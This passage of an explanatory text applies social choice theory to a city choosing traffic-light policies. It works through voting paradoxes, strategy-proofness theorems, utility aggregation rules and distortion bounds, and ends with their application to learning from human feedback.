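Now suppose the city asks residents what the lights should do in each of three situations: when commuters queue on the main road, when lorries pass at night, and when children cross near the school. In each situation the controller can run a special phase (action 1) or the normal cycle (action 0). Group 1 wants the special phase for the commuters, group 2 for the lorries and group 3 for the children. A group gains 3 if the special phase runs in its own situation, and 1 for each other situation where the normal cycle runs.

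Action 0 wins every vote, by 60 to 40, 65 to 35 and 75 to 25. Each group is on the winning side twice and ends up with a utility of 2. Each would have 3 if the lights ran the special phase in all three situations, so three fair majority votes have produced a policy that isn't Pareto-optimal.

The ballots record which action each group prefers but not which situation it cares about most. Every group wins the two votes that matter less to it and loses the one that matters more. A vote on whole policies would include that information, but it wouldn't make the choice easy:

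| Actions in the three situations | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone prefers 1,1,1 to 0,0,0. But groups 1 and 2 prefer 1,1,0 to 1,1,1, groups 1 and 3 prefer 1,0,0 to 1,1,0, and groups 2 and 3 prefer 0,0,0 to 1,0,0. These majority preferences form a cycle that the separate votes did not reveal.

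Two older paradoxes describe milder forms of this problem. In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that most voters can be on the losing side of most votes. Suppose 40 of 100 residents want action 1 in all three situations, and the other 60 form three blocs of 20, each of which wants it in a different single situation. Action 1 wins every vote by 60 to 40, but everyone in the three blocs loses two of the three votes. If the situations matter equally to them, they would prefer the opposite action in all three. The result is still Pareto-optimal, because the other 40 residents get their favourite policy.

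In Anscombe's paradox, more than half the voters each lose more than half the votes, so more than a quarter of all the individual votes are on losing sides. The paradox therefore can't occur when the winning sides average at least three quarters of the voters, a condition that Carl Wagner published in 1983.

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) show in *The paradox of multiple elections* that when people vote separately on three yes-or-no propositions, the winning combination of answers can be the one that the fewest voters chose out of all eight. Suppose that, of 13 voters, three say yes only to the first proposition, three only to the second and three only to the third. The other four voters each choose a different combination with at least two yeses. "No" then wins every vote by 7 to 6, although nobody voted no three times. Brams and colleagues also found variants of the paradox in US federal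 elections, one of which led to divided government, and in votes in the House of Representatives.

A policy that nobody put together on their own ballot isn't necessarily bad. D is every group's second choice and nobody's first. The city should worry more about getting a result that everyone rejects, and changing the voting rule doesn't remove that possibility.

Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, proved this for elections that fill several seats, and published the efficiency result as *Only a dictatorship is efficient* (2010). In the city, a situation corresponds to a seat and an action to a candidate. Their theorem assumes that voters' preferences are separable, which means that a voter's ranking of the actions in one situation doesn't depend on what happens in the others. The rule for each situation may use only the rankings for that situation,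 but different situations may have different rules. Suppose there are at least two actions in every situation, and one of these conditions holds:

- There are at least three situations.
- There are two situations, and at least one of them has three or more actions.

Then the only way to guarantee a Pareto-optimal policy is to let the same voter decide every situation.

The main step of the proof uses two situations. At first all residents prefer action 0 in both, so the city must choose 0 in both. Residents then switch to preferring action 1, one person at a time and in both situations at once. Once everyone has switched, the city must choose 1 in both. If the rule for the first situation changes its result before the rule for the second does, at some point the city chooses 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The residents who have switched are disappointed only in the second situation, and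 the others only in the first. If everybody cares more about the situation that disappoints them, they would all prefer the reverse, 0 in the first and 1 in the second. To prevent this, both results must change when the same resident switches. Benoît and Kornhauser then use a third situation, or a third action, to show that this resident is a dictator.

Majority voting is safe with two situations, two actions in each and an odd number of voters, because the majorities in the two votes share at least one voter, who gets their favourite policy. It is also safe if some whole policy is a Condorcet winner, because each of that policy's actions then wins its own vote. Plurality is safe if all residents rank the situations in the same order of importance and would never give up their favourite action in a more important situation for any gain in less important ones. The three groups are far from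 meeting that last condition, since each cares most about a different situation.

Benoît and Kornhauser concede that in a large electorate, almost any outcome will be somebody's favourite and therefore Pareto-optimal in the strict sense. This is less reassuring for policies than for small committees, because there can easily be more policies than voters. Twenty situations with two actions each already allow 1,048,576 policies, so even a million voters could not make every policy somebody's favourite. A result can also be very unpopular without being every voter's last choice. In one of Benoît and Kornhauser's examples, with separable preferences and nine possible outcomes, plurality voting elects an outcome that every voter ranks seventh.

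Separability is a strong assumption for traffic lights, since a long green light at one junction may help only if the next junction can absorb the cars. Suppose each of two junctions has settings a, b and c, and four equally large blocs of voters favour the combinations aa, ac, cb and bb. If everyone votes for their favourite combination one junction at a time, a wins at the first and b at the second, each with half the votes. Benoît and Kornhauser show that the resulting combination, ab, can be every voter's last choice.

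Brams and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to let people vote directly on combinations, for instance with a Borda count. For the three situations, a Borda count over all eight policies (with half a point for each tie) elects 1,1,0 with 412.5 points, ahead of 1,1,1 with 400. The winning policy is Pareto-optimal, but it gives group 3 nothing.

Another option is to count each resident's list of preferred actions as one vote for a whole policy and adopt the most common list. Benoît and Kornhauser note that this always gives a Pareto-optimal result. In the city, group 1's favourite, 1,0,0, wins with 40 votes. The other 60 residents then get a utility of 1 each, less than the 2 they got even under the dominated policy.

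## Can stakeholders be expected to vote honestly?

When everyone votes honestly, the Borda count elects B from the shortlist of A, B and C, with 110 points to 105 for A and 85 for C. But group 1 can do better by lying. Each of its 40 members who ranks B last instead of second moves a point from B to C.

| Members of group 1 who rank B last | Winner | Utility to group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | B | 4.6 |
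| 5 | A and B tie | 6.6 or 4.6 |
| 6 to 19 | A | 6.6 |
| 20 | A and C tie | 6.6 or 3.8 |
| 21 to 40 | C | 3.8 |

No member can change the result alone, so the group has to agree on how many of them will lie as well as which lie to tell. If all 40 members notice that B is the rival and rank it last, they get C, their worst outcome. If each of them tosses a fair coin to decide whether to lie, C wins outright about 44% of the time. If each lies with a probability of 30%, A wins more than 98% of the time. Even the coin toss raises the group's expected utility, because replacing B with A gains 2 points of utility and replacing it with C loses only 0.8.

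These odds apply only if everyone else votes honestly. Suppose 12 members of group 1 rank B last, which leaves A with 105 points, B with 98 and C with 97. If nine members of group 2 respond by ranking C above B, C wins with 106. Group 2 prefers C to A, so it gains from responding, and group 1 ends up worse off than if nobody had lied.

Other lies are less risky, and every rule used so far is vulnerable to at least one of them. Each row below assumes that the other residents vote honestly, and the lie still works if the whole group tells it.

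| Rule and shortlist | Honest winner | Lie | Liars needed | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: A, B, C | A | Group 2 votes for C instead of B | 16 | C |
| Borda: A, B, C | B | Group 3 ranks A above C | 6 | A |
| Instant runoff: A, B, C | A | Group 2 ranks C above B | 6 | C |
| Ranked pairs: A, B, C, D | D | Group 1 ranks B above D | 26 | A |

The last row shows that strategic voting can defeat even a Condorcet winner such as D. When 26 members of group 1 rank B above D, B appears to beat D by 61 to 39. Ranked pairs accepts that result before considering D's 60 to 40 victory over A, then discards D's victory because it would complete a cycle.

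### Why another voting rule won't help

Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in work published in 1973 and 1975, that this problem is general. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives a precise statement. If a rule uses ranked ballots, and no element of chance, to choose a single option, at least one of these is true:

- Somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.
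- One voter is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
- At most two options can ever win.

The theorem can be proved from Arrow's. Suppose that under some rule no voter can gain by lying, and that the rule never elects a policy that everyone ranks below another. We can compare policies A and B by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping their order, and seeing which one wins. If rearranging the other policies on one voter's ballot changed the winner from A to B, a voter who prefers B would gain by making the change, and a voter who prefers A would gain by undoing it. Since no voter can gain by lying, the winner can't change. The comparison therefore depends only on how voters rank A and B, which is Arrow's independence condition. A longer argument shows that these comparisons never form a cycle, and Arrow's theorem then implies that the rule has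 a dictator.

Gibbard's 1973 result also covers ballots that aren't rankings, such as grades or proposed weights. If at least three outcomes are possible and no voter can force whichever one they like, somebody's best ballot will sometimes depend on how others vote. Suppose residents may approve as many policies as they like, and the policy with the most approvals wins. A member of group 1 should approve only A if the contest is between A and B, but should also approve B if it is between B and C. Both ballots are consistent with her ranking, but to choose between them she has to guess how others will vote.

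Like Arrow's theorem, this theorem still applies after the city removes dominated policies, because residents may still rank A, B and C in any order. It also applies if the city also removes any policy that every ballot ranks below the same alternative. That step depends on the ballots, so it is part of the voting rule, and the theorem covers the whole procedure.

### Median rules for two objectives

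The theorem assumes that voters may rank the policies in any order. With two objectives, preferences along the front are single-peaked if the front bulges outward and residents have convex preferences. Some voting rules then give nobody a reason to lie.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules under which each voter names only a favourite, and found all those that are strategy-proof, treat voters alike and always pick a Pareto-optimal option. For n voters, each of these rules adds n − 1 fixed ballots, called "phantom voters", to the real ones and elects the median of them all. The city sets the phantoms' positions, and they don't move, unlike the phantoms in the budget rules. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, connect this phantom description with another based on which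 coalitions of voters can win.

A city can use the phantoms to favour one end of the front without giving residents a reason to lie. In the two-objective version of the example, 35 residents want the policy that scores 5 on speed and 9 on safety, 25 want (7,8) and 40 want (9,1). With 99 phantoms, the winner is the 100th of 199 ballots, counted from the safest. If the city divides the phantoms as evenly as possible between the two ends, (7,8) wins, as it does under the ordinary median. If it puts 66 at the safest policy, (5,9), and 33 at the fastest, (5,9) wins. A faster policy would then need votes from 67 residents to win, and only 65 want one.

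A similar solution exists when preferences are single-crossing, as they always are on a two-objective front if voters weight the objectives linearly. Saporiti (2006) showed in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains* that, with such preferences, a rule can be strategy-proof, treat voters alike and respect unanimous favourites only if it is a median rule with all n − 1 phantoms at the two ends. The two-thirds rule above has this form.

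### More objectives bring the dictator back

In *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, Zhou (1991) studied goods that everybody shares, such as the residents' traffic lights. He proved that if the decision has more than one dimension and voters may have any continuous and convex preferences, every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial. He proved a similar result for voters who also want more of every good.

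Moreno's *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for pure public goods economies when preferences are monotonic* assumes only that utility functions are continuous and increasing. If three or more undominated outcomes can win, a strategy-proof rule must be dictatorial whenever utilities are strictly increasing. These conditions match a Pareto front almost exactly. The two-objective exception therefore depends heavily on convex preferences. Without them, residents can rank three undominated policies in any order, even with only two objectives. Even one pedestrian who finds a compromise on crossing time useless is enough to cast doubt on a median rule.

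Neither theorem settles what happens when every resident has linear weights, because a rule then has to deter lying by fewer kinds of voter. Suppose the city mixes its policies and each of the 100 residents decides where 1% of the probability goes. The lights then run A with probability 40%, B with 35% and C with 25%, for a return of (5.2, 5.4, 4.4). No resident is a dictator, and nobody with linear weights gains by lying, since each resident does best to put her 1% on her favourite policy whatever the others do.

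The rule is no longer strategy-proof if voters can have other convex preferences. For example, a resident who judges the lights by their lowest score would put her 1% on C here, because safety is lowest. If quiet were lowest, she would put it on B instead, so she needs to know how the others voted to vote well.

### Leaving the choice to chance

A city that runs only one policy could apply those same probabilities in a single draw, by picking one resident's ballot at random and running the policy ranked first on it. Under this rule, called the random ballot, honesty is always best because a voter's ballot matters only if the city draws it.

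Gibbard studied rules that use voters' rankings to set each option's probability of winning. He showed that if no voter can ever raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities lie behind their ranking, then the rule is a lottery among simpler rules, each of which either lets one voter's ballot decide the outcome or allows only two fixed options to win. The random ballot is a lottery among rules of the first kind. A city could use rules of the second kind by drawing two policies at random and holding a majority vote between them.

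Gibbard showed that, with at least three options, only lotteries among dictators remain if the rule must also avoid electing any policy that everyone ranks below another. This requirement excludes random pairs because the draw might produce two policies that everyone ranks below a third. A city that knows its shortlist contains no such policy doesn't need the requirement, so it could still use random pairs. With A, B, C and D on the list, D would win half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, whereas the random ballot would never elect D.

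Gibbard thought all these rules were grossly defective ways to make a community's decisions. They can miss an obvious compromise. Suppose half the residents weight speed, quiet and safety at .35, .6 and .05, and the other half at .05, .3 and .65. The first half values A at 6.2, B at 6 and C at 2.8, while the second values C at 6.4, B at 6 and A at 2.6. The random ballot gives an even gamble between A and C, which is worth 4.5 to everybody, although B would give everybody 6. The only strategy-proof rule that never produces a lottery everyone would trade for another is a fixed dictatorship.

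### Learning from people who answer strategically

Reward learning raises the same problem, because people who compare answers or policies can misreport which they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models k labelers, each of whom has a weight for every feature of an option and compares n pairs of options. A strategic labeler tries to change the learned policy by answering as if she had different weights.

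Labelers can manipulate two methods designed for diverse preferences. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises total utility while allowing for uncertainty, and MaxMin-RLHF maximises the utility of the worst-off labeler. In an example for the first method, one labeler cares only about feature 1 and the other only about feature 2. Option a scores ½ on both features, and option b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both labelers answer honestly, the method selects a, which has a total utility of 1 against ¾ for b. If the first labeler pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as she likes feature 1, a's apparent total falls to ½. The method then selects b, and her utility rises from ½ to ¾.

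A single labeler who lies can do almost unlimited damage to Pessimistic Social Welfare. Suppose everyone except one labeler wants feature 1, and option a has plenty of it. Option b has a tiny amount of feature 2, which only she wants, and a large amount of feature 3, which nobody wants. If she claims to care intensely about feature 3, b is chosen, and she gains almost nothing while the others lose nearly everything. This works only if she can claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. If the system required each person's weights to sum to one, as the city does, a lone liar would have much less influence.

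Insisting on honesty can lose just as much utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, in the worst case, a strategy-proof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total utility, or 1% with 100 labelers. A dictator does this badly when she picks an option that only she likes over one that is worth almost as much to her and just as much to everyone else. Random ballots do no better if each labeler has a different favourite and all share a second choice that they like nearly as much. These cases are extreme. In the traffic example, a dictator from group 1 would select A, which has the highest average utility of the four policies.

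Their own algorithm accepts a small incentive to lie. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from her comparisons, along with a range of uncertainty.
2. Take the median weight for each feature separately, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

With k labelers, n comparisons per labeler and d features, the most that a labeler can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), provided that her comparisons cover the possible policies well. The loss of average utility is at most on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), so it approaches zero when there are many labelers and each makes enough comparisons.

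These guarantees require that the system can set every feature independently of the others. The best policy then turns each feature fully up or down, depending on the sign of its median weight, and lying about a feature can only move the result away from what the voter wants. But if the features are speed, quiet and safety, and everybody wants more of each, then one policy is best on all three and there is no trade-off to vote on. The algorithm handles disagreement about whether a feature is good or bad, but not the residents' disagreement about how much of one good thing to give up for another.

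The bound on lost utility also depends on the median weight approaching the average as more labelers join. That happens when opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in general. The city's vote on three separate situations is a counterexample. The system could set each action independently, but following the median on each one produced a policy that every resident liked less than one particular alternative. Adding residents in the same proportions would not change this result.

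That vote was strategy-proof, because each resident's preference about one situation didn't depend on the others. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the general result for such preferences. If every combination of decisions must be possible, the strategy-proof rules are those that decide each issue separately, based on which groups of supporters are large enough to win. The chapter adds that these rules, though they give voters no reason to misreport their preferences, are generally not Pareto-optimal.

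### How much a manipulator needs

The theorems prove that a profitable lie exists, but a voter may not find it. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, reviews work on how hard the search is for one voter who already knows all the other ballots. Under Borda and many other rules, the voter can use a simple method, which is to rank the policy they want first, then fill each further place with any policy that can go there without beating it. Under instant runoff and ranked pairs, the problem is NP-hard.

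This difficulty grows with the number of options, so it gives a city choosing among four policies little protection. Four policies can be ranked in only 24 ways, and a manipulator can try them all. Lack of information is a bigger obstacle. Group 1 has to know the Borda totals to within a few points to be sure of keeping its number of liars between 6 and 19. An opinion poll or a trial vote could reveal those totals.

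Another reply is that large electorates discourage manipulation because one vote rarely changes the result. If 100 people choose between two policies by tossing fair coins, they tie about 8% of the time. A million people tie about 0.08% of the time, and far less often if the electorate leans even slightly one way. A resident of a big city who acts alone therefore has little reason to work out a strategic ballot.

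Organised groups are different because their influence depends on their share of the vote. Group 1 needs just over 5% of the residents to rank B last, whether the city has 100 voters or a million. If a consultation is small, with a dozen associations casting one ballot each, every participant has a real chance of changing the result and probably knows what the others want. Puppe and Rollmann's five-person groups voted strategically in similar conditions.

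Strategic voting can elect a different policy from the one an honest runoff would choose. In the traffic example, an honest runoff between the two leading policies elects A, but group 2's switch under plurality elects C. This contradicts one defence of strategic voting that Conitzer and Walsh mention, that supporters of a hopeless candidate who switch to a stronger one merely reproduce the result of a runoff. They also mention an argument that supporters of democracy shouldn't worry about manipulation. But they point out that voters may desert an option they all like because each expects the others to desert it, and the published result would then hide how popular it was. Strategic voting also lets well-informed voters gain at the expense of the rest, and everybody spends effort on tactics.

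### Changing the electorate instead of the ballot

A strategy-proof rule protects only against people who misreport their own preferences. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, defines manipulation much more broadly, as any action that alters a society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits the person who acts. He sorts the possibilities by what they change:

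- **Standing**, or who counts. Designers can give a vote only to their allies. Outsiders can intimidate voters, tell them the wrong date or, in Baum's most extreme cases, kill them.
- **Measurement**, or what the process records as people's values. Designers can ask loaded questions, and others can spread disinformation or force a group to assimilate.
- **Aggregation**, or how the values are combined. Designers can choose a method because it favours their side, as politicians do when they redraw electoral districts.

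These methods can be more effective than lying. Six members of group 1 had to misreport their preferences to make A win the Borda count. If three members of group 2 miss the vote because somebody gave them the wrong date, B loses six points and A wins by 105 to 104. Registering six more commuters who share group 1's ranking and report it honestly would also elect A, by 117 to 116. Baum notes that if AI systems ever count as members of society, somebody could create voters by copying software.

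Baum's paper lists possible manipulations, drawn largely from the history of elections and political violence, without estimating how likely each one is. He acknowledges that few AI systems based on social choice exist outside research. His definition of manipulation is also broad enough to cover things that most people would welcome. Campaigners who show residents accident figures from the school crossing may change as many rankings as a disinformation campaign does, and Baum counts ethics teaching and the movement for women's suffrage as good manipulations.

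Telling good influence from bad therefore requires a standard that doesn't come from the vote. Baum suggests three possible tests: whether an existing social choice process, such as the law, permits the action; whether the action improves how the process counts people and their values; and whether it is right according to some independent ethical theory. The residents can't vote on who is entitled to vote, because somebody has to decide that before the first vote.

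## Should ballots record how strongly stakeholders feel?

A ranked ballot shows that group 1 prefers A to B, but not whether the difference is 2 points of utility or 0.02. If the city instead asks residents how much utility each policy gives them and adds up the answers, it runs A, because A gives the average resident 5.12 points and B gives 5.10. The city also runs A when it averages residents' weights.

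Ranking policies by their total value to residents meets close counterparts of all Arrow's conditions. Totals can't form a cycle, a policy that everyone values more has a higher total, and nobody is a dictator. The comparison between A and B depends only on how much each resident values those two policies. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which covers only rules that use nothing but residents' rankings.

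### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Adding utilities makes sense only if a point means the same for everyone. If we stretch group 2's scale by 5%, the averages become 5.19 for A and 5.22 for B, and B wins. A stretch of just over 2% is enough for B to win, even though group 2's ranking of the policies and its trade-offs between speed, quiet and safety stay the same.

Watching how people behave won't reveal the right scale. As Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation*, a person's best policy stays the same if we double her rewards or add a constant to them, so her actions fit all those scales equally well. Asking her gives her a reason to exaggerate, and group 2 would need to exaggerate very little.

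Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that recording how strongly residents feel doesn't escape Arrow's theorem if the city can't compare those strengths between residents. Suppose the result must stay the same however we stretch or shift each resident's scale separately, and the comparison between policies A and B may use only each resident's scores for those two policies. For anyone who prefers A, we can choose the scale so that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and we can do the reverse for anyone who prefers B. This leaves only who prefers which policy, so the rule is working from rankings again.

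The city could impose a common scale, for example by scoring each resident's worst listed policy 0 and best listed policy 1. With A, B and C on the list, A wins with 47.1 points, against 46.4 for B and 35 for C. But if the city drops B, every resident gives 1 to either A or C and 0 to the other, and C wins by 60 to 40. This rule therefore violates independence, because the scores for A and C depend on which other policies are listed. It also gives a resident who barely notices the lights as much influence as one who can't sleep because of them.

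Requiring everyone's weights to sum to one, as the example does, is another convention of this kind. It amounts to assuming that everyone cares equally about the lights overall. That may be a reasonable way to treat citizens equally, but it's a decision about fairness that no measurement can confirm.

### Other ways to combine utilities

The sum can favour a policy that is very bad for some people, as long as others gain enough. Three other rules give more weight to those who do badly. If uᵢ is the utility of group i and nᵢ is its size, the formulas are:

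- **Sum:** n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + n₃u₃
- **Worst-off rule:** the smallest of u₁, u₂ and u₃
- **Nash product:** u₁ × u₂ × u₃
- **Generalized Gini function:** w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + w₃u₍₃₎, where u₍₁₎ is the lowest of the three utilities, u₍₃₎ is the highest, and the weights are positive and decreasing

Here the Gini weights apply to the groups' positions from worst-off to best-off, not to objectives. If all the weights were equal, the Gini function would rank policies by the average of the groups' utilities. If w₁ were one and the others zero, it would rank them by the utility of the worst-off group.

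D wins under all of these rules except the sum. It gives every group 5, while A, B and C each give some group only 3.8. D's Nash product is 125, compared with about 115 for each of the others. With Gini weights of .5, .3 and .2, D scores 5 and the others score 4.6.

These versions of the last three rules ignore group sizes. To count residents equally, the city can raise each group's utility in the Nash product to the power of its size. D still beats A, B and C, but if mixed policies are allowed, the winner is a mix of about 51% A and 49% B, which gives Group 3 only about 4.2.

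Each rule requires a different kind of comparison between people. The table shows which changes of scale can never alter the winner:

| Rule | Stretching one person's scale | Adding a constant to one person's scale | Stretching everyone's scale equally | Adding the same constant to everyone's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Can alter it | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Worst-off rule | Can alter it | Can alter it | Safe | Safe |
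| Nash product | Safe | Can alter it | Safe | Can alter it |
| Generalized Gini | Can alter it | Can alter it | Safe | Safe |
| Any rule that uses only rankings | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Stretching one group's utilities doesn't change the winner under the Nash product, because it multiplies every policy's score by the same number. But the city has to decide what counts as zero, perhaps each resident's situation under the old lights. If we add 2 points to everything group 2 reports, A beats D by 176 to 175, although group 2 likes A least. Under the worst-off rule, stretching or shrinking one group's scale can change the winner. If we shrink group 2's scale by a quarter, D gives that group 3.75, while the lowest utility under B is group 3's 3.8, so B wins.

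### Mixed policies and fairness

If D were not available, the city could get the same result by running A, B and C a third of the time each. The mix scores 5 on the generalized Gini function, while each policy alone scores 4.6, because a different group is worst off under each one. A mix never has a higher sum than every policy in it, because its total is the average of theirs.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) proves that the best mixed policy scores at least as high on the generalized Gini function as the best deterministic one. This is true by definition, because a deterministic policy is a mixed policy that gives one action a probability of one. More usefully, the function is concave, so a mix never scores below the average score of the policies it combines. The function is concave because the score is the lowest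 weighted total across all ways of assigning the weights to people, and a minimum of linear functions is always concave.

The gain is in expected utility. If the lights switch among A, B and C every hour, each group's good and bad hours even out over a month. But if the city draws one policy at random and runs it for a year, one group has a utility of 3.8 for the whole year.

Siddique and colleagues also show that a policy can be fairer if it takes past rewards into account. Suppose two people have received 10 and 0 so far, and the Gini weights are .8 for the lower amount and .2 for the higher. One action would now give them 0 and 10, and another would give them 5 each. If we count only future rewards, the first action scores 2 and the second scores 5. If we count past rewards too, the first leaves both people with 10 and scores 10, while the second leaves them with 15 and 5 and scores 7.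 A traffic controller could similarly track which streets have had cars waiting longest.

They tested three learning methods based on the generalized Gini function in simulations of two endangered species, a resource-gathering game and an online shop with seven products. In all three settings, their methods had higher welfare scores than the standard multi-objective methods. The method that randomises and tracks past rewards scored highest in the first two. In the resource-gathering game, its distribution was also less equal than those of the two simpler versions, because a policy can raise its Gini score by collecting more in total.

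The "users" in these simulations are objectives. For example, Siddique and colleagues balance sea otters against the abalones they eat. The results therefore don't show what happens when people disagree about how much each species matters. The same mathematics works if each entry in the list is a stakeholder's utility, but the designers would then have to know those utilities and make them comparable.

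They also show that some policy with the highest Gini score is always best under some set of linear weights. This depends on allowing mixes of policies. In the earlier example, which had no mixes, (4,4) has the highest Gini score under weights of .8 and .2, with 4 against 2.6 for both (9,1) and (1,9), but no linear weights select it. If mixes were allowed, an even mix of (9,1) and (1,9) would beat it with a Gini score of 5.

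### What rankings leave out

If the city doesn't ask for utilities, a voting rule may pick a policy with a low total because the ballots can't show the difference. Distortion measures how bad this can get. It is the largest possible value of

(highest total utility of any policy) / (total utility of the winner)

over all ballots and all utilities that fit them. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, give a simple example. Half the voters prefer policy a and half prefer b, and the rule picks a. Perhaps a's supporters are almost indifferent and value both policies at about ½, while b's supporters value b at 1 and a at 0. The average utility is then ¼ for a and ¾ for b, so the distortion is 3. If the rule had picked b, the same problem could have arisen the other way round.

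Most results assume that each voter's utilities sum to one, which again fixes a common scale. On that assumption, we can work out how badly each winner could turn out in the traffic example, given the residents' rankings of A, B and C:

| Winner | Largest ratio that fits the rankings | Ratio with the residents' actual utilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.19 | 1 |
| B | 5.50 | 1.004 |
| C | 7.60 | 1.07 |

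The worst case for B, the Borda winner, is that group 1 cares only about A, group 2 barely distinguishes the three policies, and group 3 likes C and A equally but gets nothing from B. The residents' actual utilities are far from this, so B loses less than half a percent. Distortion bounds the worst-case loss, which can be a poor guide to the typical loss.

For m options, these are the main bounds:

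- Plurality has a distortion of at most m². Its winner is the first choice of at least a share 1/m of the voters, and each of them values it at 1/m or more. No rule that avoids chance does better in how the worst case grows with m.
- The Borda count has unbounded distortion, as does any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. D wins under both because every group ranks it second. If residents cared only about their favourites, D would be worth nothing to anybody.
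- With chance, the distortion can grow roughly in proportion to √m, and no rule can improve on that growth.

These bounds would be a poor guide for choosing a rule. They favour plurality, which most experts on voting reject, and count against D because of utilities the residents don't have. One simple lottery that comes close to the √m bound picks a policy at random half the time. The other half, it gives policies 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ points for first to fourth place on each ballot and picks one with probability proportional to its total points. With the city's ballots, each of the four policies would have a 24% to 26% chance, so the ballots would hardly affect the result.

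Stronger assumptions give better guarantees. Metric distortion assumes that voters and options are points in a space and that each voter ranks the options by distance. The aim is to minimise the total distance from the voters to the winner. Without chance, the best possible distortion is 3, however many options there are. With lotteries, no rule can guarantee a distortion much below 2.11. Ye (2026), in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, reduced the best known guarantee for lotteries from 2.753 to 2.5.

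Ye's rule chooses between two lotteries with equal probability:

- A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other lottery would beat it in an average head-to-head vote. For A, B and C, it gives 50%, 20% and 30%.
- The veto lottery starts each policy with its share of first places. All voters then steadily reduce the score of their least favourite remaining policy until no score is left, and each policy's probability is proportional to its average score during the process. For A, B and C, this gives about 45%, 40% and 16%.

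The city would therefore run A with a probability of about 47%, B with 30% and C with 23%. Ye proves that no other way of combining these two kinds of lottery gives a better guarantee.

The metric assumption is questionable for traffic lights. It implies that if two residents both love policy A, and one of them also loves policy B, the other can't dislike B very much. But a driver may like A for its speed and a pedestrian may like it for its safety, and they may disagree completely about B if it is faster and less safe.

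### Can noisy answers reveal intensity?

People sometimes choose the option they like less, and they do so more often when their preference is slight. The pattern of their answers could reveal how strongly they feel, even if nobody asks them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much this helps when developers train language models on comparisons from many users.

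In their model, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A higher β means that answers follow utilities more reliably. If each user answered the same questions many times, the developer could work out the differences between that user's utilities. In practice, each user may answer only one question, and even infinitely many users can't then reduce the distortion below

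(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The proof uses many options and a small minority that cares only about option a. The minority values a at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values a at 0 and all other options at a tiny ε. If the minority's share is p, it raises a's share of the vote against any other option by p(σ(β) − ½), and the majority lowers it by about (1 − p)βε/4. We can choose p so that these cancel and every comparison comes out at 50–50. No method can then tell which option is a, but a's average utility exceeds that of the others by a factor of

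p / ((1 − p)ε) = (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½)

which is the same bound. The curve σ flattens out, so a preference a hundred times as strong doesn't change the answers a hundred times as much. At β = 1 the bound is only 1.08, but at β = 5 it's 2.53. More reliable answers thus make the worst case worse, because they say less about how strong the preference is.

The bounds for particular methods differ widely. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback behaves like the Borda count here, while an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find a maximal lottery. Developers usually require the trained model to stay close to the original one.

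| Method | Distortion with no closeness requirement | Distortion when the model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning from feedback | Between about β and the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β or have no limit |
| Nash learning | About β/2 for large β, the best possible | The same |

The exponential growth comes from violating independence. Suppose nearly everyone likes c best and somewhat prefers a to b, while a tiny minority loves b. Most comparisons involve c, and because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does. The reward model therefore scores b above a. If the trained model must stay close to an original that almost never produces c, it effectively chooses between a and b, and it picks b because of comparisons with an option it can barely use. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares the policies that are allowed.

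The model still requires comparisons between people. It assumes the same β for everyone, so a resident who answers carelessly appears to have weaker preferences than one who answers carefully. The city would be treating consistency as a measure of how much the lights matter to people.

Later work has tried to reduce the loss by using more information:

- *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also uses how long people take to answer. In its model, the distortion falls to one, meaning that the method finds the best option for the average user once it has enough data.
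- *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks at which participants or groups cause the loss that Gölz and colleagues measure in total.
- Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let a system treat groups of users differently. Their method achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap.

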